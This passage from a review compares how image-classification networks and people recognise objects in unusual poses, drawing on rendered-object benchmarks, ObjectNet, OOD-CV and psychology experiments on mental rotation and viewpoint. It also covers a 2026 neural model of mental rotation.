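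Architecture again made little difference. After fine-tuning, the drops in accuracy when the pose varied ranged only from 46.4 to 56.4 points. Four of the designs came in two versions, one trained on ImageNet and one on ImageNet-21k. ImageNet-21k has about twelve times as many photographs, but training on it reduced the average drop only from 50.4 to 47.7 points. CLIP, tested without training on the renders, fell from 30.1% to 16.0% accuracy when the pose varied. A version trained on 2 billion images instead of 400 million fell from 31.9% to 15.9%.

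This is a much smaller benefit from data than Abbas and Deny found. Their leading networks, Noisy Student and SWAG, were not among these 11. The tests also differ, because the ImageNet photographs used for fine-tuning show their categories in at least some variety of poses, while the 11 networks learned the 54 categories from a single pose.

The other team wanted renders that looked less artificial. *PUG* (2023) used Unreal Engine, software for making video games and films, to render 724 3D models from 151 ImageNet categories. The pose images show each object against plain salt flats, turned about one axis. The pitch and roll angles all lie at least 45° from upright. These are some of the results, for networks released up to 2023:

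| Network | Training images | ImageNet photographs | Yaw | Pitch | Roll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million | 81.5% | 38.0% | 23.6% | 22.9% |
| Swin | 1.2 million | 83.6% | 56.9% | 35.3% | 34.2% |
| DINOv2 | 142 million | 84.5% | 47.5% | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| BiT | 300 million | 80.3% | 42.1% | 23.6% | 22.8% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 400 million | 62.9% | 41.6% | 23.8% | 20.9% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 2 billion | 66.6% | 43.8% | 24.8% | 21.8% |

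Accuracy in the yaw column is low even though yaw leaves the object upright, so many of these renders must be hard to recognise in any pose. The quality of the 3D models varies, and ResNet-101 never recognised the submarine, the shirt or the loupe but recognised the soccer ball in every picture. Comparing the columns is therefore safer than treating any one of them as an estimate of real-world accuracy.

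Of the 13 networks tested, 12 kept only about 50% to 62% of their yaw accuracy when the object pitched or rolled. The other scored below 1% throughout, about what guessing among 151 categories would give. Swin, trained only on ImageNet, was the most accurate in all three columns. BiT did no better than ResNet-50 on pitch and roll, despite being trained on 300 million images.

*PUG* also reports no statistically significant link between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on varied poses. This is weak evidence that no link exists. The published p-values match a sample of nine networks, and a correlation across nine networks must reach about 0.67 to be significant. The measured correlations were 0.18 for yaw, 0.29 for pitch and 0.45 for roll. Among the 38 networks that Abbas and Deny tested, those with the best ImageNet scores tended to lose less accuracy on unusual poses.

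### Several changes at once

Outside a laboratory, an object may be both tilted and far away, so Abbas and Deny combined random rotation about all three axes with a reduction in size, on a grey background. Some objects were so small that the researchers could barely recognise them. Accuracy fell 24.5 to 78.2 percentage points from the upright view, and the best network classified 75% of the images correctly.

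A simple formula predicted most of these results well:

accuracy with both changes = accuracy with rotation alone × accuracy with the size change alone

Suppose a network is right on 90% of rotated objects and 80% of shrunken ones. For objects that are both rotated and shrunken, the formula predicts an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, which is what we would expect if the two changes caused failures independently. If every object misclassified when rotated was also misclassified when shrunken, accuracy would stay at 80%. If the two groups of failures never overlapped, it would be 70%. An accuracy below 70% would mean that some objects were classified correctly after either change alone but not after both.

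The formula's success suggests that rotation and size do not interact strongly on average, but it doesn't prove that their effects are independent for each object. If half of the objects were always recognised and the other half were recognised 80% of the time when rotated and 60% when shrunken, the average accuracies would be 90% and 80%. With independent failures for each object, the combined accuracy would be 74%, rather than the 72% given by multiplying the averages, because the same objects are difficult in both cases.

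If accuracies kept multiplying as more changes were combined, a network that was 90% accurate under each of five changes would be correct on 59% (0.9⁵) of images with all five. With ten such changes, it would be correct on 35%. Abbas and Deny infer that small weaknesses would compound in this way, but they tested only rotation and size together, so the figures for five and ten changes are extrapolations.

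### Can training data cover every combination?

Training on every combination of pose and other factors is difficult because each added factor multiplies the number of combinations. Ibrahim and colleagues used 11 values each for pose, position, size and lighting colour, and 10 backgrounds, which gives 11⁴ × 10 = 146,410 combinations per object. They rendered 1,000 of these for each object. Rendering all of them for their 2,700 objects would have taken about 395 million images, more than JFT-300M contains, even with pose reduced to 11 values. *Deep Nets* (2018) calls this a combinatorial explosion and argues that big datasets alone can't overcome it, except in fields such as medical imaging where the surroundings vary little.

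The product formula also suggests a way to improve robustness with less training data. If failures really are independent, the training data does not need to cover combinations of changes. Each change could have its own training pictures, and raising the accuracy under each of five changes from 90% to 99% would raise the combined accuracy from 59% to 95%. However, whatever a network learns about a change has to carry over to objects that it has not seen undergo that change.

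Robustness to pose carries over between objects of the same category. Ibrahim and colleagues trained networks on some objects in many poses and the rest only in the standard one. When 5% of the objects appeared in varied poses, fine-tuned networks averaged about 35% accuracy on new objects in varied poses, hardly better than when none did. The average rose to 58% when a quarter of the objects varied and 64% when half did, but only to 69% at 95%. Meanwhile, accuracy on the standard pose fell from about 86% to 73%, so the gap narrowed partly because the networks got worse on the standard pose.

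The networks were bad at transferring what they learned about pose from one category to another. The researchers varied the pose in half of the 54 categories and kept the other half in the standard pose. On varied poses, the second half scored about 60 points lower than the first, and only categories very similar to a varied one avoided the largest losses. A likely reason is that in such a training set, an unusual pose is a clue that the object belongs to one of the varied categories. A network can score well in training by using that clue, but it will then mislabel objects from the other categories when they appear in unusual poses.

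The way a network stores what it has learned may decide whether knowledge carries over. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained networks on images with two labelled attributes, such as colour and shape, and withheld some of the combinations. More images of the same combinations did not improve accuracy on the withheld ones, while a greater variety of combinations did. They also proved that two combinations per attribute value are enough if the network's internal representation is a sum of separate parts. For an object and its pose, such a representation would be

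h(object, pose) = u(object) + v(pose)

Tipping over any object would then change h by the same amount, so a network that learned the effect from trucks could apply it to buses.

*PUG* directly tests this property in vision-language models. The researchers changed one aspect of a picture, recorded the direction in which the representation moved, and compared that direction across different animals, with 1 meaning identical directions. Changing the background scored 0.78 on average, while changing the camera's yaw showed little or no such regularity. The measure would miss an orderly change of another kind, such as a rotation of h, but the results give no sign that these models store viewpoint separately from the object. *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations (2020)* found that two separate networks, one trained to name the category and the other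 the viewpoint, handled unseen combinations far better than one network that did both, although the shared network did better on combinations that had appeared in training.

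## Is pose itself the cause of the drop?

The fall in accuracy on rotated renders has several possible causes besides pose. Renders may look unlike photographs, particularly from below. The background may be missing, or may not suit a tipped-over object. The image may show too little of the object for anyone to name it, or ImageNet's labels may be so fine-grained that near misses count as errors. If these accounted for most of the drop, we would learn little from the experiments about how networks handle pose.

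### Do renders look wrong to a classifier?

The basic control is to render the same object upright. If the artificial look of the renders lowers accuracy, it should do so there too. Abbas and Deny found no sign of this. ResNet-50 was right on 93% of their upright renders, compared with 76.1% of ImageNet photographs, and all 38 networks did better on the upright renders than on ImageNet. Their choice of objects explains part of this difference, but the result shows that the networks could classify objects accurately despite the materials, lighting and rendering software.

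Alcorn and colleagues found that renders can be easier to classify than photographs. Some of the 150 internet photographs that Inception-v3 had mislabelled looked like ordinary ImageNet pictures. When the researchers rendered their 3D models in the poses from these ordinary-looking photographs, Inception-v3 labelled about 45% of the renders correctly. But they had picked the photographs because the network failed on them, so almost any second image would tend to do better.

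The upright control doesn't cover surfaces hidden in the upright view. A 3D truck designed to be seen from the side may have only a plain plate for its underside, so a view from below would be both unusual and unrealistic. But most of Abbas and Deny's networks had nearly as much trouble with in-plane rotation, which reveals no new surfaces, as with rotation in depth. Poor 3D models are therefore unlikely to explain most of the drop, though photographs of real objects are a more direct test.

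### Why did videos of real objects cause so little trouble?

Dong and colleagues fooled ResNet-50 with seven of the eight physical objects they filmed, but they had searched for viewpoints that cause errors. Abbas and Deny wanted to go beyond synthetic images, so they tested their networks on Co3D, a dataset of videos that workers filmed while walking in a full circle around an object. They took 1,000 frames from each of ten categories, including bicycles, toasters, toilets and bananas.

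For comparison, they used photographs of the same categories from ImageNetV2, a newer collection that other researchers gathered in the same way as ImageNet. Accuracy was 10.4 percentage points lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, which may be because networks have become tuned to the particular photographs in ImageNet. Accuracy on Co3D was a further 5.2 points lower. Four networks trained on very large collections did nearly as well on Co3D as on ImageNetV2.

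A loss of 5.2 points is far below the 29.5 points that the same networks lost on renders, but walking round an object changes little except its yaw. If a worker holds a phone 1.5 metres above the floor and 1.5 metres away from a bench whose middle is half a metre high, the camera looks down at about 34° (the angle whose tangent is 1/1.5) all the way round. The bench stays upright, and its underside stays out of sight. To film it from below, the worker would have to lie on the floor or turn the bench over, and fixed objects such as parking meters can't be turned over.

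The 5.2 points don't measure the effect of yaw alone either. Each video keeps a single object centered, which probably helps a classifier, while blurred frames probably hurt it.

### ObjectNet and the dispute over it

*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) collected pictures of real objects in unusual poses from 5,982 paid workers, who positioned and photographed the objects at home. A phone app told each worker which object to use and randomly chose one of four rooms, one of 50 orientations and one of three camera angles (from above, from the side or at 45°). The app showed the orientation as a box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, and workers could usually match it to within about 20°. The researchers discarded about half of the pictures and kept 50,000, in 313 categories, 113 of which are also in ImageNet.

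On the categories that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, six ImageNet networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. In a preliminary test, seven people were asked which objects were present and answered correctly about 95% of the time, so most of the photographs show enough to identify the objects.

To see how much each factor contributed, Barbu and colleagues then ranked its settings from best to worst separately within each object category, and averaged the ranked results across categories. For ResNet-152, they report a gap between the best and worst settings of 20 points for orientation, 15 for camera angle, and 15 for room. Orientation and camera angle both change the pose, so an upright chair seen from above can look the same as a chair lying on its back seen from the side.

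This kind of ranking produces a gap even when a setting has no effect. Suppose a network is right on 29% of photographs in every room, which is ResNet-152's overall score. A category has about 160 photographs, or 40 per room, so chance alone gives the accuracy in each room a standard deviation of

√(0.29 × 0.71 / 40) ≈ 0.07, or 7 percentage points.

The best and worst of four such rooms would differ by about 15 points on average, as much as the reported gap. For the three camera angles, chance would produce a gap of about 10 points. These chance gaps are somewhat smaller in categories where the network's accuracy is very high or very low. With 50 orientations, each category has only about three photographs per orientation, so chance gaps would be even larger. The breakdown therefore can't establish how much of the drop came from pose. The same objection applies to the finding that accuracy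 mostly returns to ImageNet levels when only the better settings are counted.

Barbu and colleagues also tested whether the look of the photographs explained the drop. They retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some ObjectNet pictures and tested it on others. Eight pictures per category raised its accuracy from 29% to 39%, and 64 raised it to 50%. On other collections, eight pictures typically add about 37 points. Style seems not to be the main difficulty, because retraining would probably have corrected for an unfamiliar style more easily. However, clutter might be just as hard to correct for in this way as pose is.

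Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, argued that clutter was a major cause of the drop. ImageNet photographs usually show one object close up, while many ObjectNet photographs show several, and a network that names the wrong one is marked wrong. In a fuller analysis, *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), Borji drew boxes around the objects in all 18,574 photographs from the shared categories and gave networks only the contents of the boxes. Accuracy on bananas, for example, rose from 26.88% to 70.3%.

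Cropping raised scores by 10 to 15 points over the published ObjectNet results, leaving a gap of roughly 25 to 35 points. The gain was 20 to 30 points with Borji's own code, which gave lower scores on the uncropped photographs. Borji estimates that a gap of at least 15 points would remain even if the published scores rose by 30 points.

Some of that remainder has causes other than pose. Borji also found wrong labels, dim lighting, atypical objects and categories that are hard to tell apart, such as bath towels and bed sheets. Hands cover part of the object in many photographs, and this is hard to separate from pose because a worker asked to photograph a teapot upside down may have to hold it. ObjectNet shows that classifiers trained on ImageNet do much worse on household objects in varied positions, but it does not reliably measure how much of the drop is due to pose.

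### Can photographs isolate pose?

Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021) came closer to isolating pose in *OOD-CV*. They used photographs of objects from ten broad categories, such as bus, chair and aeroplane. Annotators had measured each object's 3D pose by fitting a 3D model to it. The researchers divided the photographs so that no pose in the test set appeared in the training set, and added pictures from the internet. They also tried to keep shape, texture, background and weather similar between these test photographs and the training photographs. Every picture was a crop of one object, which answers Borji's main objection to ObjectNet.

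*OOD-CV-v2* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with a larger test set. The table shows ResNet-50's accuracy in both versions.

| What was new in the test photographs | OOD-CV | OOD-CV-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.2% | 83.9% |
| Pose | 73.8% | 76.1% |
| Background | 78.7% | 65.1% |
| Pose and background | 60.7% | 43.5% |

When only the pose was new, the drop was 11.4 points in the first version and 7.8 in the second. In the second version, pose had a smaller effect than shape, texture, background, weather or occlusion. In the first version, background had the smallest effect, so the order depends heavily on which photographs the researchers happened to find.

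Changing pose and background together lowered accuracy more than their separate effects would suggest. In the first version, ResNet-50 kept 87% of its normal accuracy when the pose was new and 92% when the background was new. If the two effects were independent, it would keep about 80% when both were new, for an accuracy of 68%, but its actual accuracy was 60.7%. In the second version, the same calculation gives 59%, and the actual accuracy was 43.5%. A new background may therefore make a new pose harder to handle, although each row of the table uses different photographs, and those in the last row may be harder for other reasons.

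The measured effect of pose could be too low or too high. It could be too low because ResNet-50 had already been trained on ImageNet, the source of some OOD-CV photographs, so its training may have included some of the "new" poses. A pose that is new to the training set also need not be as extreme as a bus on its roof. The effect could be too high because other factors may contribute to the drop. *CNS-Bench* (2025) suggests that OOD-CV does not fully separate its factors and that image quality, size and noise cause part of the drop. Its evidence comes from the weather photographs, but the same could be true of the pose photographs.

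### Are the background or the labels to blame?

Plain backgrounds help separate the effect of pose from that of scenery. Inception-v3 correctly named most of Alcorn and colleagues' ordinary views against empty white, so it did not need scenery to recognize them. The random poses mostly had no upright road or horizon to conflict with a tilted bus, but accuracy still fell sharply. A mismatched scene can make recognition harder, as Abbas and Deny found for their best networks, but a large drop can occur without one.

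Fine labels lower accuracy in every pose, so they can explain a *drop* only if fine distinctions get harder when the object turns. This probably happens to some extent, since a minivan and a beach wagon differ in profile, which a view from below hides. But YOLOv3 still failed when tested with broader labels, and ResNet-50 still lost accuracy on new poses with the ten categories of OOD-CV. The best network that Abbas and Deny tested also confused very different objects, labelling a tank as a shield and a chair as a plough. In many poses it labelled a bicycle as a unicycle, which is closer to the kind of error that broader labels would eliminate.

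### Views that hide the object

Images from accidental viewpoints, such as a painting seen edge-on, leave out information that a viewer would need. Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not all Views are Created Equal*, looked for such viewpoints by measuring how quickly a network's internal representation changes as the camera moves. They define the instability of a view v as

instability(v) = average of d(h(v), h(u)) over the neighbouring views u

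Here h(v) is the network's representation of the view, and d is the cosine distance, which is 0 when two representations point in the same direction and grows with the angle between them.

Accidental viewpoints tend to score highly because a small camera movement can change the image a lot. For example, a painting 100 cm wide and 3 cm deep looks 3 cm wide from the edge. If the camera moves by 5°, the front of the painting comes into view and adds nearly 9 cm to the visible width, making it almost four times as wide. The same movement from directly in front of the painting changes the image very little.

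The researchers applied the measure to nine networks, using 8,200 3D models of household products from the Amazon-Berkeley Objects (ABO) collection, with a render every 5° around each object. For each network, they labelled as unstable the 3% of views with the highest scores. An automatic procedure sorted these views into two groups according to their representations. The tighter group was mostly accidental views, and the researchers called the other group out-of-distribution because it contained many uncommon orientations. In the 2025 conference version of *Not all Views are Created Equal*, they renamed this group "other" and noted that it also includes views with sudden changes in lighting.

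The table shows CLIP's accuracy on each group. Because ABO's 103 categories overlap, the researchers preferred top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's first five choices.

| Type of view | ABO, top-1 | ABO, top-5 | ABO, top-10 | Co3D videos, top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 40.23% | 68.74% | 79.97% | 78.58% |
| Unfamiliar ("other") | 22.47% | 42.56% | 56.05% | 68.45% |
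| Accidental | 0.84% | 3.00% | 4.85% | 48.36% |

On unfamiliar views, CLIP kept 56% of its stable-view accuracy when only its first choice counted, and 70% when the correct label could be anywhere in its first ten. Strict labelling therefore exaggerates the relative drop, but the drop is still substantial under the looser scoring.

The 3.00% is lower than the 4.9% expected from picking five of the 103 labels at random, so CLIP systematically ranked wrong labels above the right one for these views, perhaps the labels of objects that really are thin.

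The comparison is somewhat circular because CLIP's own representations determined which views went into which group, and CLIP is also likely to mislabel a view that it represents strangely. The researchers compared the groups with a human annotator's judgements on 1,000 accidental and 1,000 non-accidental views. The nine networks agreed with the annotator on 78.3% of the views on average, and CLIP had the lowest agreement, at 68.84%. The 3.00% figure therefore applies to views that are accidental according to CLIP, which are not quite the same views a person would pick.

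Comparing networks helps show whether an image is difficult or a network is weak. Michalkiewicz and colleagues measured how much two networks' groups of views overlapped by dividing the number of views in both groups by the number in either. The overlap averaged 0.52 for accidental views and 0.12 for unfamiliar ones. This makes sense if accidental views depend mostly on the object's geometry, while unfamiliar ones depend on how each network was built and trained.

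Even an accidental view may contain some usable information. A single new layer trained on CLIP's representations of 80% of the ABO objects correctly named 63.19% of the accidental views of the remaining objects, compared with 89.62% of the stable ones. Some of this accuracy may come from guessing the most common category for a given shape. For example, if most of the thin strips in a product catalogue are wall art, "wall art" is a sensible guess for any thin strip.

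Uninformative views also seem too rare to explain most failures on random poses. Even for a flat object, only about 9% of camera directions lie within 5° of edge-on. About 7% lie within 30° of directly below an object, where a jeep can look like almost any other car. But when Alcorn and colleagues changed only pitch and roll, Inception-v3 mislabelled each of their vehicles in at least 83% of poses.

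### Which errors should count?

Abbas and Deny's best network labelled a hammerhead shark with a hidden head as a tiger shark. If 70% of all photographs showing such a body without a visible head were of tiger sharks and 30% were of hammerheads, "tiger shark" would be the best answer anyone could give from the image alone. But every shark in the test is a hammerhead, so that answer is always marked wrong.

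It seems reasonable to count an error against a model only when the image contains enough information to rule out the model's answer. By this standard, "tiger shark" is excusable here, but "harp" would not be. The model's confidence also matters. With the invented percentages above, the ideal output is a probability of 0.7 for tiger shark and 0.3 for hammerhead. A model that gives tiger shark 0.99 is far too confident, even though its label is excusable, and top-1 accuracy scores both outputs the same.

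Michalkiewicz and colleagues suggest that models answering in sentences could express uncertainty, but LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model built on CLIP, often did not. It described a ceiling light seen from an accidental viewpoint as a white rocket or space shuttle, and a tufted couch as a close-up of a mobile phone.

A researcher could also remove ambiguous images from the test, but someone has to decide which images are ambiguous. A network's own instability score is a poor guide, because removing every unstable view would also exclude some that are clear to people but unfamiliar to that network. Abbas and Deny, who knew what each object was, did not estimate how many of their renders were ambiguous. A fairer test is to show the same images to people who have not been told what the objects are.

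## How well do people recognise objects in unusual poses?

Psychologists have timed people's responses to rotated objects for more than fifty years. Given enough time, people name a tilted drawing of a familiar object about as accurately as an upright one, but more slowly. This delay suggests that people either don't remember objects in a form that is independent of pose, or can't derive that form equally easily from every view.

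### Comparing rotated block figures

In *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, Shepard and Metzler (1971) had eight adults each judge whether the two line drawings in 1,600 pairs showed the same figure. Each figure was an arm of ten cubes joined face to face, with three right-angled bends. In half of the pairs, both drawings showed the same figure, in orientations that differed by 0° to 180° in steps of 20°. In the other half, one figure was a mirror image of the other, so no rotation could make them match. Using mirror images kept participants from telling the figures apart by a feature that only one of them had.

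Participants were wrong on just 3.2% of the pairs on average, and even the least accurate was wrong on only 5.7%. Their times varied much more. A correct "same" answer took about 1 second when the two orientations matched and 4 to 6 seconds when they differed by 180°. In between, the time rose in a straight line, roughly

time = 1 second + angle / (60° per second)

The line relating response time to the angle between the two figures was almost the same whether a figure had turned in the picture plane or in depth, although a turn in depth changes the image in a much more complicated way. All eight participants reported imagining one figure turning until it lined up with the other. Shepard and Metzler called this mental rotation and estimated its average speed at 60° per second. They left out views in which one part of a figure completely hid another, so the speeds may not be equal for rotations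 that do hide parts.

Telling a figure from its mirror image is also a different task from naming an object, since a bus is still a bus when mirror-reversed. The experiment is good evidence that people can rotate objects mentally, but not that they need to do so to recognise a familiar one.

### Naming tilted drawings

Jolicoeur (1985), in *The time to name disoriented natural objects*, timed people as they named drawings rotated in the picture plane. In the first experiment, 16 students named 36 watercolour drawings at six orientations, 60° apart. Each drawing appeared once in each of six rounds, at a different orientation every time. In the first round, students took 129 milliseconds longer to name upside-down objects than upright ones. A second experiment used black-and-white outlines to remove colour as a cue, and rotation slowed naming more. A 120° rotation added 280 milliseconds in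 the first round, compared with 102 in the watercolour experiment.

The error rates hardly changed with orientation:

| Clockwise turn | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 5.0% | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| 60° | 4.2% | 2.8% | 4.4% |
| 120° | 3.6% | 2.5% | 5.3% |
| 180° | 4.7% | 3.5% | 5.1% |
| 240° | 4.3% | 3.9% | 4.6% |
| 300° | 3.0% | 3.0% | 5.0% |

Only the third experiment shows any sign that students named upright drawings more accurately, by about two percentage points. The figures include hesitations such as "um", which set off the voice-operated timer, so students gave wrong names even less often than the table shows. However, they had plenty of time to look. *The effects of plane rotation on the recognition of brief masked pictures* (1998) found that tilting a picture makes recognition worse when people see it only briefly.

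In the third experiment, 36 students named one set of drawings for five rounds and then switched to a new set. The delay caused by tilt shrank over the five rounds but returned in full with the new drawings, so the students had evidently learned something about those particular pictures rather than a general skill of recognising tilted ones. They were slower to name objects they rarely came across in everyday life, but tilt slowed them by about the same amount for rare and common objects.

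To test whether people name tilted objects by mentally rotating them, Jolicoeur asked 12 other students which way each object would face if it were upright. A half turn added 425 milliseconds to this decision. If the students were mentally rotating the objects, their speed was about 420° per second, seven times the speed for block figures. Tilts of up to 120° slowed the decision about as much as they slowed the naming of drawings that were new to the students. Jolicoeur concluded that naming such drawings might also involve mental rotation.

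Equal delays are weak evidence that two tasks use the same process, and these two tasks differ in other ways. Practice reduced the delay caused by tilt in naming but not in the left-or-right decision. Later experimenters used an after-effect in which a still picture seems to turn after people have watched something spin. The apparent turning changed how long people took to decide which way an object faced, but not how long they took to name it. So people probably do not need mental rotation to name a tilted object, even though tilt slows them down.

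### Which views do people find easiest?

Jolicoeur rotated his drawings only in the picture plane. Palmer, Rosch and Chase (1981) studied views from different sides of an object and introduced the term "canonical" for the ones people prefer. In *What object attributes determine canonical views?*, Blanz, Tarr and colleagues (1996) report four experiments with 15 familiar objects. In the first, people ranked 12 photographs of each object by how good the view was. In the second, people imagined each object from its name and described which surfaces they could see. In the third, people took their own photographs of the objects. In all three, people favoured views from between the front and the side, which show many surfaces at once. In the fourth, people named the objects, and they answered faster the closer the view was to the preferred one.

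Blanz and colleagues let 64 people turn 3D models freely on a screen and choose the best view for a sales brochure. The choices clustered tightly. For a cow, cars and chairs, the main clusters were 35° to 42° to one side of the front and 8° to 15° above the horizontal. For aircraft, people chose views from below as well as from above, perhaps because they usually see aircraft from below.

Canonical views seem to be easy to recognise both because people see them often and because they show more of the object. With unfamiliar shapes, participants in a study by Blanz and colleagues had no single favourite view, but they avoided accidental views and views that hid parts. Blanz and colleagues also describe an experiment by Edelman and Bülthoff (1992) in which people learned new objects from films that showed a wide range of views equally often. People then recognised some of those views faster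 and more accurately than others, which frequency cannot explain. These differences became smaller in a second session.

In *View-specific effects of depth rotation and foreshortening on the initial recognition*, Lawson and Humphreys found that people had more trouble naming familiar objects in foreshortened views, in which the object's length points towards the viewer. But after naming an object in one foreshortened view, people named it in another at least as fast as in a more typical view.

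### Recognition from parts

Biederman (1987), in *Recognition-by-Components*, proposed that people recognise an object as an arrangement of simple volumes he called geons, such as blocks, cylinders and cones. On this theory, the visual system finds the edges in an image, divides the object where its outline bends sharply inwards, identifies each piece as a geon, and looks for a similar arrangement in memory.

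The theory depends on properties of edges that survive most changes of viewpoint. A straight edge in an image nearly always comes from a straight edge in the world, because a curved edge looks straight only from a few special directions. Biederman listed five such properties: straightness, smooth curvature, symmetry, parallelism, and edges that meet at a point. They are enough to sort geons by four features:

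- the edge of the cross-section is straight or curved (2 options);
- the cross-section looks the same after both reflections and quarter turns, after reflections only, or after neither (3);
- along the geon's axis, the cross-section keeps its size, expands, or expands and then contracts (3);
- the axis is straight or curved (2).

This gives 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 36 geons. The arrangement matters as much as the parts. A curved handle on the side of a cylinder makes a cup, while the same handle across the top makes a pail.

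The theory also predicts which views should be hard. A cylinder seen end-on looks like a disc and may hide other parts behind it, so the visible parts no longer match those in memory. An upside-down object shows the right parts, but the ones that were on top are now underneath. Biederman suggested that this change in "top-of" relations could explain Jolicoeur's delays without mental rotation. It is less clear why naming times already rise at 60°, when most of an object's top parts are still above the rest.

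Biederman tested the importance of parts by erasing pieces of line drawings. If the remaining lines suggested the wrong parts, people named fewer than 25% of the objects, even with five seconds to look. In another experiment, people saw drawings for a tenth of a second with 65% of the outline missing. Their error rate was 54% when the gaps were at the corners, where edges meet, and 31% when they were in the middle of edges.

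Those experiments show that parts matter, but not that recognition carries over from one view to another. Biederman relied on studies of repeated naming to support that second claim. Bartram (1974) had people name 20 pictures over eight rounds and found that they sped up as much when each round showed the object from a new angle as when the same picture was repeated. Biederman and a colleague found no effect of viewing angle in four experiments of their own.

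Biederman and Gerhardstein (1993) stated three conditions under which a rotation in depth should have little or no effect on recognition. The object must divide into geons, its arrangement of geons must differ from those of the other objects in the task, and both views must show the same arrangement. In their experiments, a brief look at a familiar object helped people name it later from another side. People could also recognise new objects across rotations without practice if the objects had distinctive geons.

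### Recognition from stored views

The main alternative is that people remember how an object looked from particular directions. Tarr and Pinker (1989), in *Mental Rotation and Orientation-Dependence in Shape Recognition*, tested whether people store one such view or several. They taught people names for new, letter-like shapes, each in one orientation, and then had them practise naming the shapes in a few others. At first, people named a shape more slowly the further it was turned from the orientation they had learned. With practice, they became almost equally fast at all the practised orientations. When Tarr and Pinker then introduced new orientations, naming times rose with the distance from the nearest practised one. Neither a single orientation-free description nor a single stored view would produce this pattern.

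Bülthoff and Edelman (1992) found a similar pattern for rotations in depth. Their objects looked like unfolded paperclips or lumpy amoebas, and people learned each one from two directions 75° apart. People made the fewest errors on new views between the two learned ones, more on views beyond them, and the most on views reached by turning the object about a different axis.

A simple model shows why in-between views would be easier. Suppose that each stored view v_i responds to a new view v according to the angle d between them, and that recognition depends on the total response:

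match(v) = sum over i of exp(−d(v, v_i)² / 2σ²)

If the stored views are at 0° and 75°, and σ is set to 40° for illustration, a new view at 37.5° has a match of 1.29 because both stored views contribute. A view at 112.5° is also 37.5° from its nearest stored view, but its match is only 0.66 because the other stored view is too far away to add much.

### Why are new objects harder than familiar ones?

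Bülthoff and Edelman's participants were less accurate on new views, whereas Jolicoeur's were mostly just slower, partly because the studies used different objects. The bent wires all consist of the same kind of part and differ only in their angles, which change in the image when the wire turns. People can tell a bus from a chair by coarse differences that remain visible after most rotations. *The effects of plane rotation on the recognition of brief masked pictures* supports this explanation, since tilt impaired recognition more when the wrong alternatives looked similar to the object in the picture.

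Experience is the other likely reason. Someone who has seen chairs from many sides has many stored views to draw on. If those views are 60° apart in a circle around the chair, every view on the circle is within 30° of a stored one. Someone who has seen a new object from only one side may face a view 180° from the stored one.

Both theories can therefore explain why familiar objects are easier to recognise, so a new object with distinctive parts is the better test. *Testing conditions for viewpoint invariance in object recognition* reports two experiments that met all three of Biederman and Gerhardstein's conditions. People still became slower and less accurate as the angle between the learned view and the test view grew, both when naming the objects and when comparing one with another shown just before. This is hard to reconcile with a theory in which such rotations don't affect recognition.

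Biederman and Bar (2000) questioned whether experiments that teach people arbitrary names for new objects show how the mind stores objects. If an experimenter always put tables on the left of the screen and chairs on the right, people would use position to tell them apart, but that wouldn't show that the mind stores a table as a thing on the left. People who learn a made-up name for a new object might similarly rely on the angle from which it is shown. The objection applies to naming tasks more clearly than to comparisons between two pictures, where people have no name to learn. In *Recognizing Depth-Rotated Objects*, Biederman (2001) still held that geons explain how easily people recognise rotated objects, including new ones.

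The two positions moved closer together, though neither won outright. Even in 1987, Biederman had allowed that people may store a separate description of a familiar object's parts for each orientation, which is already a kind of stored view. In *Priming of Depth-Rotated Objects Depends on Attention and Part Changes*, Thoma and Davidoff studied priming, the benefit of having just seen the same object. When a rotation changed which parts were visible, priming fell more for objects that people had attended to than for objects they had ignored. This fits a mixed account in which people describe the parts of whatever they attend to and also keep a record of the view. By 2017, Tarr and another psychologist, Hayward, described the two kinds of information as encoded "concurrently". The remaining disagreement was mostly about how much a new viewpoint impairs recognition, and when.

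### A working model of mental rotation

Neither theory explains how a brain could mentally rotate an object it has seen from only one side. Khazoum, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments*, built a neural network that compares Shepard and Metzler's figures by rotating one of them internally. To inform the model, they first had 15 participants (after four exclusions) compare figures in virtual reality that differed by a yaw of 0°, 60°, 120° or 180°. In one version of the task, participants could turn one of the figures with a thumbstick, but the figure disappeared while it was turning.

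Participants answered correctly 91% of the time without the thumbstick and 95% with it. They made only about one turn per trial, often a large one, and usually stopped within 45° of a perfect match. Khazoum and colleagues inferred that people compare rough descriptions, each of which holds for about a quarter of a full turn. Their model has three parts:

1. An equivariant encoder converts a single image into a 3D grid of numbers, which the model can rotate like an object.
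2. A second network reads the grid and describes the figure as a list of nine steps from cube to cube, such as "up", "left" or "back".
3. A third network compares the two lists. It answers "same" or "mirror image", or it orders a turn of 90° either way or of 180°, after which the second network reads the rotated grid again.

The model was right on 96% of pairs of figures it had not trained on. It made an average of 0 turns at 0°, 0.71 at 60°, and 1.03 at both 120° and 180°. These averages follow from the quarter-turn rule. A yaw of 60° moves a randomly oriented figure into a new quarter in 60/90, or 67%, of cases, and a yaw between 90° and 180° always does. If each turn takes a fixed time, the predicted delay rises up to 90° and then stays flat. But the response times of Shepard and Metzler's participants kept rising up to 180°, which Khazoum and colleagues acknowledge the model can't explain.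 The model's errors also did not match people's from pair to pair.

Removing parts of the model gave mixed support for the idea that rotation is necessary. Ordinary networks trained directly on pairs of images did no better than chance on new figures rotated in depth, though they coped with rotation in the picture plane. But when the researchers kept the 3D grid and the lists and removed only the ability to rotate the figure, accuracy was 97%. Rotation helped only when they shrank the third network to a single layer, where accuracy was 96% with rotation and 86% without. The model shows one way to do mental rotation, but it doesn't explain why people would need it. It also handles only block figures seen from one height, and the researchers supplied the scheme for describing them.

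### Do young children rotate objects mentally?

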